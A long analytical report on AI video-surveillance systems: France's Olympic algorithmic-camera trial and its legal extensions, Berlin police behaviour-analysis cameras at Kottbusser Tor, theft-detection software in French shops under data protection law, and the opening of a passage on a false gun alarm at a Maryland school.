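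In Paris, the software for detecting people on the ground after a fall confused people with any object of similar size, so police dropped this event before operational use. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person. These errors were more basic than what the committee saw as the main difficulty, which was distinguishing people who had fallen from those who had sat or lain down deliberately. Fire detection doesn't require inferring anyone's intentions, but it also failed because the detectors reacted to car headlights, emergency lights, illuminated signs and low sun on fountains. Only Cannes tried weapon detection, which at first produced false alarms over outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose. It later detected soldiers' rifles, but also children's toy guns.

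Each alert showed the type of event but did not mark the part of the image that had triggered it. RATP would have liked such a marker, but SNCF preferred its operators to examine the picture without a hint. SNCF's choice is workable for the listed events, since an operator can see whether someone is on the track. But examining the picture takes time, and some operators said the cause was not always easy to find.

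### Disagreement about the results

The Comité d'évaluation called the trial's operational value "limited but real". It found that very few interventions had depended on the software: one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. RATP counts 62 interventions, but the committee describes these as cases passed to the control room, only some of which led staff to act. The organisations replied that the Games were a poor test because so many police and volunteers were present. This objection is reasonable. One of SNCF's alerts concerned a person who had crawled under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, and on an ordinary night there might have been nobody nearby to notice.

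The committee concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in its design or operation. It found no discriminatory use, though it considered the risk real. It based its finding on discrimination mainly on how the organisations chose their events, stations and cameras. That finding does not rest on a comparison of error rates between groups, so it provides little evidence about people whom the software misread, such as those sitting on station floors.

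The committee found one procedural failure. On 25 July 2024, the prefect signed the order covering the start of the Olympics, but published it five days later, after the cameras had started. Few people could have challenged the order in court before it was published. The Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, warned that such challenges were impossible in practice. Deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise later relied on this warning in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° CL54*, which would have required publication a month in advance.

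The public learned little about the trial. Committee members who knew about it often missed the posters, some of which were only A4 size, and SNCF's web page about it had 32 visitors during the Olympics. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% approved of AI cameras that spot risky situations without recognising individuals, but only one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was. This approval is not a substitute for consent from the passengers on camera, who had no right to object.

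La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, told the committee that the Games were a pretext for bringing the technology into French law, and that its permanent use was already planned. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human-rights association, feared that the trial would make people accept intrusive surveillance and that operators would rely on the machine instead of watching the video themselves.

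Both associations also argued that the software processes biometric data, because it analyses silhouettes or the way people walk. The committee disagreed because nothing in the detection software was used to identify anyone. European data protection law defines biometric data as data on physical or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" unique identification. The two sides therefore disagree about whether data that could single someone out count as biometric when nobody uses them that way. The committee's reading fits how the four organisations worked, while the associations give more weight to how the same footage could be used later.

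Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended an extension. Their assessment of the results is hard to dispute, because the trial produced so few measurements. But an extension is justified only if the next trial measures what the first one missed, above all recall and performance on ordinary days. Otherwise each inconclusive trial becomes a reason for another. In a 2019 paper on facial recognition, the CNIL had warned that experiments must not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation appeared, the Paris police prefect told deputies that he strongly favoured renewal.

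### Extensions since 2025

In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the first attempt to extend the trial, which would have continued it to March 2027. Parliament had added the extension to a law on transport security, and the Council found that it had too little connection with the original bill. The Council did not rule on the cameras themselves. In a note on the next bill, the Ligue des droits de l'homme (LDH, 2025) cites the same decision for the rule that the state may not delegate general police powers to private parties.

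Article 35 of the next bill, on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, extended the trial. In December 2025 Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement N° CL7*, described the extension as lasting two more years and tried to delete it. From the other side of the chamber, Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement N° CL44*, proposed limiting the trial to the dates of the Games, 1–17 February 2030. Both amendments failed. The extension evidently became law, since amendments to a later bill would change the year in the existing article from 2027 to 2030. It ends in 2027, so it will not cover the 2030 Games unless Parliament renews it again.

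In May 2026, the Sénat (2026) debated a public-order bill whose Article 19 would prolong the trial and widen its scope. After the article dropped out of the text in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, the government proposed an amendment to restore it, with an end date of 31 December 2030. Supporters there wanted to add certain particularly sensitive places to the events that the 2023 law covers. They argued that the software still does not recognise faces, identify anyone or make decisions. Socialist deputies proposed ending the trial in 2027, arguing that its results were already known.

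None of these documents gives the final vote on Article 19. The Senate lists the bill as 2026-798, the number format used for French statutes, so it has probably passed, with or without the article. The trial was therefore still lawful at the end of 2026, and it is due to end in 2027, or in 2030 if the article survived. The ban on facial recognition has held so far, but the time limit has been extended and the restriction to special events may have been loosened, which is part of what La Quadrature du Net predicted.

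### Cameras outside the trial

The closed list protects people only if camera operators follow it. The Comité d'évaluation had indications that some local authorities kept using unlawful systems after 2023, and called on the state to stop them. It cited the Saint-Nazaire bridge, where the département of Loire-Atlantique installed a system in June 2023. The prefecture opposed the system, and the département took the matter to court. The 2023 law also does not permit theft detection in French shops.

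Software that searches recorded footage comes under different rules, which let police use it in criminal investigations. In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six towns formal notice to correct their use of one such product, BriefCam. The CNIL had learned that police had used the product's facial recognition in one investigation.

*Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, October 2026) reported that Toulouse had tested a controversial program. The article quotes a speaker who imagines that the law might one day allow a live search for a person from a photograph, for example in a terrorism case, and says the technology is ready. Whether Toulouse's test was lawful depends on what the program did and whether it analysed live images or recordings made available to investigators.

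## Behaviour-analysis cameras in Berlin

Since October 2026, Berlin police have continuously run software at Kottbusser Tor that searches camera footage for signs of violence. Berlin has no list of events that the software may flag, unlike France, where a decree lists eight for algorithmic cameras. Kottbusser Tor is a roundabout with an underground station, housing blocks, shops and snack bars. The police class it as a crime hotspot, and people who are homeless or use drugs spend much of their day there.

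### From the camera to the patrol

About 30 cameras film the square. According to *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), the software fits a pose skeleton to each person and expresses their posture and movement as numbers, which it compares with patterns from its training data. It also examines the whole image to judge the context. If it rates a scene as likely enough to matter to the police, a monitor in the control room switches on and shows it.

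An officer then dismisses the alarm or sends a patrol, which may search people or check their papers. Oliver Türpe, the chief digital officer of the Berlin police, told the city parliament's interior committee in June 2026 that officers would have to give a reason for either choice. The hearing's transcript, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026), also quotes the law, which bars the software from automatically triggering any official measure.

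The officer's decision is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Kottbusser Tor is a weapons-ban zone, where the police may check people without grounds for suspicion. An officer who sees no offence on the monitor can still send a patrol, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output) may make that more likely.

The software mostly recognises actions under way rather than predicting them. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports that the software focuses on physical violence, such as hitting or kicking, and on people who have fallen. Markus Müller, who leads similar projects in Mannheim and Hamburg for the research organisation Fraunhofer, told the committee that such a system cannot prevent the first blow and can only bring help before a fight gets worse.

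Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, objected that the real task is to recognise meaning and intention, and that no sensor exists for aggression. His objection is right about an arm around a neck, which may be a hug or an attempt to strangle someone. It is overstated for a kick at someone lying on the ground, because few other actions look similar.

### From the police law to continuous operation

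Berlin's parliament changed the city's police law in December 2025. The change allowed the police to use AI video systems at crime hotspots, according to *Beauftragung einer Beratungsdienstleistung* (2026), a report by the city's interior department (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport). The city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, commented on only some of the bill's provisions because the invitation to the hearing came at such short notice, according to *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Gesetzentwurf* (2025), by her office (BlnBDI).

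On 26 May 2026 the police signed a €2.36 million contract with adesso SE, a German IT company that had competed against four other bidders (Polizei Berlin, *PolBln 057_26 KI-Videoschutz kbO EU*, 2026). At the interior committee's hearing six days later, Türpe said the police were still working on the data protection impact assessment and on the AI risk assessment for this system. He explained that nobody could know during a product-neutral tender which system would win. This is a good reason for starting the tender before the assessments were finished, but it doesn't justify signing the contract before then.

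Workers began installing the cameras on 23 August, as Schwarzbeck reported in *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* (2026). The police ran intermittent tests from 6 October and, according to Schwarzbeck's *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026), switched to continuous operation on 28 October. The trial will probably last until 2028. The next site is Warschauer Brücke, a bridge beside a railway station that is crowded in the evening.

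### A separate project for official buildings

Reports about Berlin often mention an AI that looks for people loitering without a reason. That wording comes from a different project, which aims to protect official buildings:

| | Crime hotspots | Official buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get patrols to violent incidents faster | Free officers from guard duty |
| Pilot sites | Kottbusser Tor, then Warschauer Brücke | City hall, interior department, Jewish Museum |
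| Looks for | Violence and fallen people | Intrusion, damage, abandoned objects, loitering and more |
| Cost | €2.36 million contract | €2.1 million tender |
| Start | 28 October 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 |

The police originally wanted to include the parliament building. Niklas Schrader, a deputy of the Left party, called this an affront to democratic control, and the interior senator, Iris Spranger, withdrew the plan.

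*Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* (Kurz, 2026) reports that hackers attacked the city administration in August 2026 and published almost 1.5 million files, including the full specification, Polizei Berlin's *Leistungsverzeichnis* (2026). The specification marks only three scenarios as compulsory: damage to fences or gates, objects over 30 centimetres left for at least 30 seconds, and vehicles or luggage in places where they are not allowed. The optional scenarios include climbing a wall, throwing bottles, spraying graffiti and taking photographs for a long time. They also include "loitering or walking around for no reason" and "repeated appearances", in heise online's translation.

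"For no reason" is the item on the list that comes closest to inferring an intention. Like the loitering alerts Stanley describes, the software could measure only time or movement, not the lack of a reason. Marx asked how it would tell someone loitering from someone waiting for a bus.

To detect "repeated appearances", software has to recognise a returning person in some way, but the specification rules out biometric identification. Elsewhere, it calls for software that can classify people by colour, headgear and bags, and search recordings for similar-looking objects. Such a search might miss someone who returns in a different coat, and would find someone who works nearby and wears the same coat every day.

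The specification also contains useful limits. Each alarm must show its cause in plain words and mark the relevant part of the picture, which the French alerts did not do. The alarm monitor stays dark until an alarm occurs, although officers can switch on a camera manually, which the system logs. During a demonstration, an operator can activate a mode that stops the affected cameras from raising alarms or recording.

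### What the 25% limit measures

The specification caps the average "Fehlalarmrate" (false alarm rate) across all scenarios at 25% but does not define the term. Marx took it to mean the share of alarms that are wrong, which would require a precision of at least 75%, the share of alarms that are real. It could also mean the false-positive rate, which would let the software flag a quarter of all harmless scenes.

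The software must also reach an "overall recognition accuracy" of at least 95%, which makes Marx's reading more plausible. If accuracy means the share of all scenes judged correctly, a system that flagged a quarter of the harmless ones could reach 95% only if at least four in five scenes showed a real event, and no street has that many. But the document doesn't define "accuracy" either, so a supplier and the police could later disagree about whether the system had passed.

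Marx's reading makes 25% a demanding target. He gave the example of a busy square with at least 100,000 harmless scenes a day and between 100 and 1,000 real incidents. If there were 100 incidents and the software found them all, it could raise only about 33 false alarms a day and still meet the target, or one for every 3,000 harmless scenes. With 1,000 incidents, it could raise 333, or one for every 300. By comparison, the small models that Benschop and colleagues tested on fights wrongly flagged between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4 normal clips.

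An average can also hide a scenario that works badly. If the police weighted ten scenarios equally, and nine had 17% false alarms while loitering had 95%, the average would still be just under the 25% limit. That limit is only a target, because the document uses the German words for "should" in setting the limit and "must" in the accuracy requirement. A separate limit for each scenario would protect people better, especially in scenarios that depend on guessing their reasons.

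### Experience in Mannheim and Hamburg

Mannheim has used behaviour analysis since 2018. According to Schwarzbeck, the software there distinguishes 15 categories of behaviour. The police want to detect hitting, kicking, pushing and strangling. Other categories, such as dancing, hugging and cycling, help the software tell harmless movements from violent ones. Müller said that his team trains the software on real examples of assaults and does not try to define "atypical" movement, which he doubts anyone could do.

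Barbara Slowik Meisel, Berlin's police president, seemed to expect video anomaly detection instead. She told the same committee that conspicuous behaviour should be easier to spot on Warschauer Brücke because the crowd there moves in a uniform stream. Berlin has no public list of categories that would show which of the two approaches its software uses.

After eight years of the Mannheim project, there is little public evidence of how well the system performs. Kurz notes that nobody outside the project knows the error rates. The partners planned for five years and then extended the project by three. Müller attributed the delay to the pandemic, when his team could not enter the police headquarters even to update the software. The pandemic may explain the slow progress, but it does not explain why the error rates have not been published. Müller cited surveys in which about 84% to 85% of people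 in Mannheim approved of the system. He also said it is so narrow that a man walking through the shopping streets with a rifle at the ready would not trigger it. He wants to add weapon detection next.

More is known about Hamburg, where the police tested the Mannheim system for three months on a square called Hansaplatz. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the test, told the committee that the system detected one suspected crime and eleven incidents relevant to the police, and raised more than 1,000 alarms with no criminal relevance. Marx counted 1,400 alarms, eleven of them relevant. By either count, only about one alarm in 100 was useful. The Hamburg police do not consider these figures very reliable.

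Even 1,400 alarms in three months is about 15 a day, which an officer could review in minutes, and far fewer than the 100 an hour in the earlier example of a city looking for fights. Berlin bought its system from adesso, so its results may differ from Hamburg's. Slowik Meisel said the police would have to discuss whether the system was worthwhile if 99.9% of the alarms turned out to be false, but she did not say what they would do at 99%, the rate in Hamburg.

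### Who is likely to trigger an alarm

The best evidence about who triggers false alarms comes from Knopp's interviews with senior officers and with people who use Hansaplatz. The officers named couples hugging, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground, who are mainly homeless. Some interviewees said even swinging one's legs while sitting could trigger an alarm. Knopp was not allowed into the control room and had no detailed data on false alarms, so his study identifies who triggered them but not how often. He knew of no data on people with disabilities or mental illnesses.

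So far, we have only predictions of how the software will behave at Kottbusser Tor. It looks for people who have fallen, so it will probably react to people sleeping on the pavement. The day after the launch, Schwarzbeck watched a man there get up from a mattress and lie down again, and predicted that the system would have to register him. Schwarzbeck also saw people scuffle over medicines that a man was selling. Officers came out of the nearby police station but drove away without intervening. It is unclear whether the software raised an alarm in either case.

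People who use drugs in public face a further risk, although no source lists drug use as something the software looks for. They spend long periods in front of the cameras, and some lie down or argue. When an alarm switches on the monitor, the officer sees everything else in the picture and can send a patrol to search the people using drugs. An alarm could also save someone who has collapsed after an overdose. Its effect depends on whether the officer sends an ambulance or a patrol, so the police should record which they sent.

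### What a pose skeleton hides

Müller told the committee that a stick figure is completely anonymous because it has no identity, sex, skin colour, origin or religion. The skeleton does remove the face, skin colour and tattoos, but the alarms about people lying down show that the software can still affect some groups more than others. According to Schwarzbeck, the software in Berlin also examines the whole image, not just the skeleton.

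The claim of anonymity also fails because the system has to film a person before it can draw a skeleton, and the Berlin police planned to store recordings for a month. Marx pointed out that the time stamp is enough to match a skeleton with the original video.

Gait could identify people even without that video. Marx said that researchers have had considerable success in recognising people by their walk, and that a skeleton preserves this information well. He added that a long-serving Fraunhofer employee had described the risk in a doctoral thesis, but he gave no error rates. Bad lighting, rain and overlapping bodies, which he named as obstacles to detecting violence, would also make gait recognition harder. Schwarzbeck calls a person's pattern of movement "absolutely unique", which is more than this testimony supports. The risk is probably greatest for people with an unusual walk, for instance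 because of a disability, as Schrader suggested.

Berlin's law bans using these cameras for automated remote biometric identification. The anonymity of people on the square therefore depends on this ban, not on the software reducing their images to skeletons. A later parliament could lift the ban and allow identification with the existing cameras.

Müller's stronger argument is that ordinary video surveillance records everyone indiscriminately, while software can separate the few relevant scenes from the rest. In Mannheim his system also obscures house fronts and lawns. The software would improve privacy if the police deleted the irrelevant footage at once, or if fewer officers watched people going about their day. But in Berlin it comes with round-the-clock recording at a square where the police had no comparable system before, so it does not replace a more intrusive kind of surveillance.

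### Passers-by as training material

The new law also lets the police use recordings of uninvolved passers-by to train and improve commercial surveillance software, according to heise online. But it bars using the footage to train or test programs that identify people biometrically at a distance.

Türpe said in June that the police had not yet settled the details. He expected officers to label each alarm as relevant or irrelevant, and only these scenes to be used for training. This is much narrower than using all the footage. But if most alarms are false, as in Hamburg, most of the training material would show people who did nothing wrong, and those the software wrongly flags most often would appear in it most.

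Software needs examples of both sleeping and injured people to learn to tell them apart, so a ban on such footage could preserve the errors that harm homeless people. Volunteers could stage some examples, but these might not resemble life on the square. Training only on footage that triggered alarms can teach the software to raise fewer false alarms, but that footage contains no examples of the violence the software missed.

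Passers-by have little chance to object. Schwarzbeck reports that the signs at Kottbusser Tor are slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper and do not mention training. Four men drinking beer outside a kiosk had not noticed the cameras on the wall opposite, and one of them said he wanted to be asked before anyone filmed him. Vasili Franco, a Green deputy, asked the committee whether the police would also use the footage in other AI systems or in data analysis, which he said the new law allows. He repeated the question at the end of the hearing, but neither Spranger nor Slowik Meisel answered it.

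### The case for the cameras and the objections

The police argue that they lack staff. Slowik Meisel said that almost 600 officers were guarding buildings in Berlin, and that the city could not maintain its level of security without technology. This is a serious argument for the buildings project, especially if embassies later accept cameras in place of some guards, but it does not apply to Kottbusser Tor. In Hamburg, behaviour analysis created work. Officers used to watch the video from Hansaplatz while doing paperwork, but Knopp found that the police had since set up a control room for it.

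At Kottbusser Tor, the interior department wants to find out whether the cameras can help police respond to violence more quickly and precisely, and it assumes that crime will fall as a result. Müller said that a patrol could arrive within one or two minutes. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat, described a demonstration in Stuttgart in which officers disarmed a man with a machete within 60 seconds. Marx replied that the demonstration was a staged scene with clear actions, unlike daily life in Berlin.

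Slowik Meisel also said that crime had fallen at places with video surveillance in Hamburg, Cologne and Munich. But some of those places used ordinary live video, and she stressed that cameras never work alone, so these examples cannot show what behaviour analysis adds. To measure that, the police would have to compare how often and how fast they reach victims with and without the software's alarms.

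The Senate, Berlin's city government, also emphasises that the law excludes biometric identification. This is an important limit on these cameras, but not on the police as a whole. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)* points out that the same law introduced or extended powers for automated data analysis and for comparing biometric data with publicly accessible data. The institute, which studies digital society, treats the cameras as one part of this wider expansion of police powers. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) criticises the rules for crime hotspots as vague and finds no evidence that the measures work.

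Kamp demands a strict test of whether any extension of video surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and insists that the police inform the public. In 2024 her office examined older cameras that protect the police station at Kottbusser Tor and also film the street and pavements below. BlnBDI (2025) reported that the cameras lacked a sufficient legal basis and interfered disproportionately with the rights of passers-by.

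The CCC wants Berlin to stop such projects immediately. Marx doubts that the technology can do what its supporters promise, and argues that a trial on hundreds of thousands of people should meet higher standards than laboratory research. He asked how many scenes the software had analysed, how many alarms it should have raised and how many incidents it had missed. The police could provide these figures without publishing any images.

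### Effects on the use of the square

Kamp fears that people will lose the ability to use public space anonymously, and this warning gave Kurz's interview *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* (2026) its title. The people Knopp interviewed in Hamburg disagreed about the software. Those who did not see themselves as police targets tended to welcome it, and some expected it to help them in disputes over the use of the square. Others felt permanently observed and suspected. One social worker complained that the police were always training something there.

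Social workers also told Knopp that some people had begun to avoid Hansaplatz, which made it harder to find and advise them. He attributed this to the combined effect of the many police measures on the square, so it is unknown how much the software contributed. Schrader expects similar effects at Kottbusser Tor, where clients of drug advice services, doctors and lawyers may not want the police to see them arrive. Social work organisations there had written to him with this concern. Spranger said traders and tenants had written to her in support of the cameras.

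The cameras may also affect the design of the square, because the software needs a clear view. Knopp warned that this could discourage trees, benches and sheltered corners. When Schrader asked about the trees that Berlin has committed by law to plant, Spranger said she did not think the city would now plant any in the cameras' line of sight. Fewer trees would mean less shade, which would most affect people who spend all day outdoors.

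### Plans for an evaluation

As of the June hearing, the police intended to evaluate the system themselves. Spranger left open whether the city would also commission an outside report. Kamp was sceptical about making inspections by her office compulsory.

In October 2026, the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats were preparing to form the next city government. They agreed to evaluate video surveillance in 2028 with police involvement, but left the future of the AI cameras to coalition talks due to begin in early November. According to Schwarzbeck, the Left wanted to remove the cameras, the Social Democrats were likely to defend a system they had helped to introduce, and the Greens had not declared a position. If the evaluation happens on schedule, the software will have analysed footage of the square for more than a year before the parties receive the results.

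## Cameras that flag suspected theft in shops

Between 2,000 and 3,000 French shops use software that scans video of customers for gestures that suggest theft, although no law authorises it. That estimate comes from *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Midy, 2026), a parliamentary report on a bill to legalise the practice. Paul Midy, the deputy who wrote the report, also sponsored the bill. Veesion, a French company founded in 2018, is one of the main suppliers. Software can recognise a kick or a person on a railway track without judging intent, but a customer who puts a hand in a pocket may or may not be stealing.

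### What the software looks for

In a submission to the CNIL, Veesion (2022) said its software analyses only gestures and postures, and does not recognise faces, record identities or follow a customer around the shop. Midy said such software detects actions like putting an item in a pocket or slipping a bottle under a jacket. The software runs on the shop's existing cameras and alerts the shopkeeper, who is usually too busy to watch the screen beside the till. The shopkeeper then looks at the scene and decides what to do. Midy said most simply make sure the customer stops at the till.

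When the alert arrives, the customer can usually still pay. A thief may put a packet in a bag to hide it, while a parent may do the same because a child is pulling on their other hand. Other customers may be using their own bag instead of a basket, or putting away a phone that looks like something from the shelf. The software may classify the gesture correctly in every case, but only the thief intends to take goods without paying.

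Better gesture recognition would solve only part of this problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 customers hide goods to steal them, and 50 others make the same gesture innocently. Software that recognised the gesture perfectly would raise 60 alerts, 50 of them about honest people, so its precision as a theft detector would be 17%.

### Evidence that it works

Midy told the law committee that the software cuts theft by 20% to 50%. Élisabeth de Maistre, a conservative deputy who supported the bill with reservations, put the reduction at 30% to 50%. Neither named a study. These figures also don't measure how often the software's flags are correct, because software that sent staff to check many innocent customers would probably deter thieves too.

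The CNIL said it lacked sufficiently convincing evidence that Veesion's benefit to shopkeepers outweighed the drawbacks of the "large number of false alerts". Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green deputy, read this assessment to the committee, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited the same finding as a reason to reject the bill. The supporters' estimates cannot replace an independent test that counts both the false alerts and the thefts the software misses.

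### Why a sign at the door is not consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. Walking into a shop past a sign about the cameras does not meet this standard. One customer may have read the sign and agreed, another may object but need food, and a third may never have noticed it. The shop can't tell which of them agrees from the fact that they came in. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but here they would have to leave without their shopping to do so.

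The head of the digital economy and finance department at the regulator CNIL also said in an interview that walking through an aisle is not consent to data processing (Baqué, 2025, *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL*).

Midy argues that people can't avoid public space but can always choose not to enter a shop. People can easily go elsewhere if a street has five bakeries, but not if the area has only one pharmacy, and they have fewer alternatives as more shops install the software. The CNIL raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it rejected cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops. According to *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the CNIL objected that people would effectively have to submit to facial analysis to buy age-restricted goods.

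The sign still matters, because the GDPR separately requires shops to tell people how they use their data. The CNIL wants shops to state in their notices that software analyses the images and to explain what it does. The retail trade association PERIFEM (2023) also proposed ways to inform customers better. Although a clear sign lets people go elsewhere or complain, it only informs them of the analysis.

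### Legitimate interest

Without consent, shops need another legal ground for using personal data, and the usual candidate is "legitimate interest". This applies if an organisation has a legitimate aim and needs the data to achieve it, unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh that aim.

Preventing theft is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is less clear that shops need this software to do it. Left-wing deputies argued in an Assemblée nationale amendment that there are much less intrusive ways to prevent shoplifting. It is also disputed whether shops' interests outweigh those of the people they film. IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, an article on the regulator's January 2022 draft, reports that the CNIL expected most smart cameras to fail this balancing test, especially where people would not reasonably expect such analysis.

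The regulator has since been more cautious. The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a legal summary for public streets and some places open to the public, neither excludes nor favours any legal ground in principle. A shop might therefore be able to establish a legitimate interest, but it would then face a harder obstacle.

### The right to object

When an organisation relies on legitimate interest, the GDPR lets people object to its use of their data for reasons relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The CNIL uses the term "augmented cameras" for cameras whose images are analysed automatically by software. Its summary says the right to object usually fails with these cameras, either because they capture everyone who passes and can't ignore those who have objected, or because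 applying the right would defeat the system's purpose.

Both reasons apply to theft detection. To exempt one customer, the software would first have to analyse the people in view to find that customer. It would then have to track the customer from aisle to aisle, which Veesion promises not to do. If objecting were easy, shoplifters would also have the strongest reason to object.

Companies have suggested letting people object to the analysis by making a particular gesture or wearing distinctive clothing, but the CNIL considered that an excessive burden. Veesion proposed a QR code that would switch off the camera, or a button at the shop entrance, as a temporary solution until lawmakers set clearer rules. Switching off a camera protects an objector without identifying them, but it also stops the analysis of everyone else in view, including any thief.

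Veesion also argued that a shop may refuse an objection when the security of its goods gives it a compelling reason. It cited the example of a company that keeps footage of a visitor, despite his objection, for an internal investigation. But that company needs particular recordings for a security problem it is already investigating. A shop that analyses every customer has no comparable reason to refuse an objection from someone nobody suspects.

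The company is right that the CNIL treats the right as both compulsory and unworkable. But this conflict can be resolved under Article 23 of the GDPR, which allows legislation to restrict the right if it includes safeguards. The disagreement is over who may decide that customers have to give up this right. The CNIL says lawmakers must decide, not the shop or its supplier.

### The CNIL's position and the courts

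The CNIL set out its general position in July 2022, after a public consultation. According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, most uses of augmented cameras would need a law or regulation to authorise them. The main exception is for producing anonymous statistics, for example to show metro passengers which trains are least crowded, provided the system doesn't trigger immediate action.

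The regulator reasoned that automatic analysis changes the nature of video surveillance. Veesion asked it to describe this only as a change in "uses", because the software serves the same purpose as the cameras already in shops. Veesion is right about the purpose, but the software checks every customer, while a shopkeeper glancing at a screen checks only a few.

The CNIL also warned that Veesion's technology did not meet the GDPR's conditions, according to another amendment in the Assemblée nationale. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) states that both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, have declared such software illegal, and cites a court decision of 21 June 2024. The association campaigns against the technology, but Midy, the bill's sponsor, also acknowledged to the committee that the shops' use of it was "not totally authorised".

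In January 2026 the same court ruled on the city of Nice's use of software to analyse footage from cameras at school entrances. In *Nice*, the Conseil d'État held that French law permits video surveillance of public spaces, but that the Internal Security Code does not authorise algorithms to analyse the images systematically and automatically. Although the ruling did not concern shops, it weakens their position, because the same code governs their cameras and does not separately permit them to use such software.

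### The retailers' case

Theft can cost a shop up to 4% of its turnover, according to Midy, while the average profit margin is about 2%. De Maistre put the total loss at almost €7 billion a year and said only one complaint in ten leads to a conviction. Many shopkeepers therefore see little point in going to the police.

The software costs around €20 a month for a shop that already has cameras, according to Midy, whereas opponents say that only large chains could afford it. A shop with a turnover of €500,000 that loses the full 4% to theft loses €20,000 a year. If the software cut theft by 20%, the lowest figure Midy gave, the shop would save €4,000 a year for a fee of €240. Even a 2% cut would cover the fee. This helps explain why shops install the software despite its legal status. The calculation leaves out the time staff spend on alerts and the harm to honest customers they stop.

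Supporters also cite violence and abuse against staff, which is a serious problem but a weak argument for software that detects pocketed goods. Midy's original bill covered the safety of people as well as property, but he removed the safety of people because it raised too many questions. Jean-François Coulomme, a deputy of La France insoumise, argued that alerts would put shopkeepers in more danger by drawing them into confrontations. Midy replied in effect that shopkeepers avoid trouble and rarely do more than check that the customer pays. Neither cited evidence on how often alerts lead to violence.

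The retailers' third argument, that the software does not identify anyone, is stronger. If Veesion's description is accurate, a wrong alert does not cause another when the same customer returns. But staff can confront the person on the screen without knowing their name, and in a small shop they may already know the customer and remember the suspicion.

### False accusations in American shops

The United States has looser rules. No general federal privacy law requires a shop to establish a legal ground before analysing its customers, and regulators often step in only after people have been harmed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it had linked to earlier theft or other trouble. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that false matches had led staff to follow,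 search and publicly accuse innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

Rite Aid's system mistook one person for another. Veesion's software can't make that error if it does not recognise faces, but the case is still relevant because of how staff responded to the mistaken matches. Staff checking a face match can at least compare the photograph with the customer and see that the two people look different. After a gesture alert, the images may confirm that the customer put something in a bag, but the shopkeeper still has to guess why.

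### The bill to authorise theft detection

The first version of Midy's bill would have permanently authorised the software to analyse both live and recorded images. In January 2026 the law committee turned this into an experiment modelled on the Olympic law. The rewritten bill allowed only live analysis to prevent theft and banned the use of biometric data. A decree would list what the software could detect. Shops could not use the images to train software, whereas Berlin's police law allows this for its cameras. A prefect could authorise a shop to use the software for up to five years, compared with one month at a time under the original Olympic law.

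Instead of a workable right to object, customers would receive a notice before entering. Shops would also have to keep a register of alerts. To show what share of alerts were correct, the register would need to include what each flagged customer actually did.

The bill also faces a constitutional problem. The Constitutional Council approved the Olympic cameras in 2023 partly because their use was restricted to events at particular risk of serious harm and excluded threats to property alone, whereas the shop bill's only purpose is to prevent theft. In the Assemblée nationale, Green deputies proposed changing the bill's target from theft to terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, which would have removed the reason for the bill.

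The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, passed the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026) on 16 February. The committee had wanted the experiment to run until the end of 2031 to leave time for a proper evaluation, but the text sent to the Sénat ends it on 31 December 2027. Supporters then tried to add the same experiment to a public-order law known as RIPOST through an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, but a joint committee of both houses removed it. RIPOST became law in the summer of 2026 and extended the Olympic trial to 2030.

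In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net reported that the separate bill had stalled and that many shops were still installing the software. If the Senate passed the bill unchanged in early 2027, less than a year would remain to write the decree, certify the software, authorise the shops and test whether the alerts are right.

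## A false gun alarm at a Maryland school and the limits of human review

Police in France and Berlin and the suppliers of shop cameras all promise that a person decides what happens after an alarm. This safeguard failed at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, when software flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. Three officials looked at the images and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed the student.

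### The intended checks

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County's school district introduced it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. Matthews reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections above a set threshold and forward some to the district, whose safety staff check them and decide whether to involve the police.

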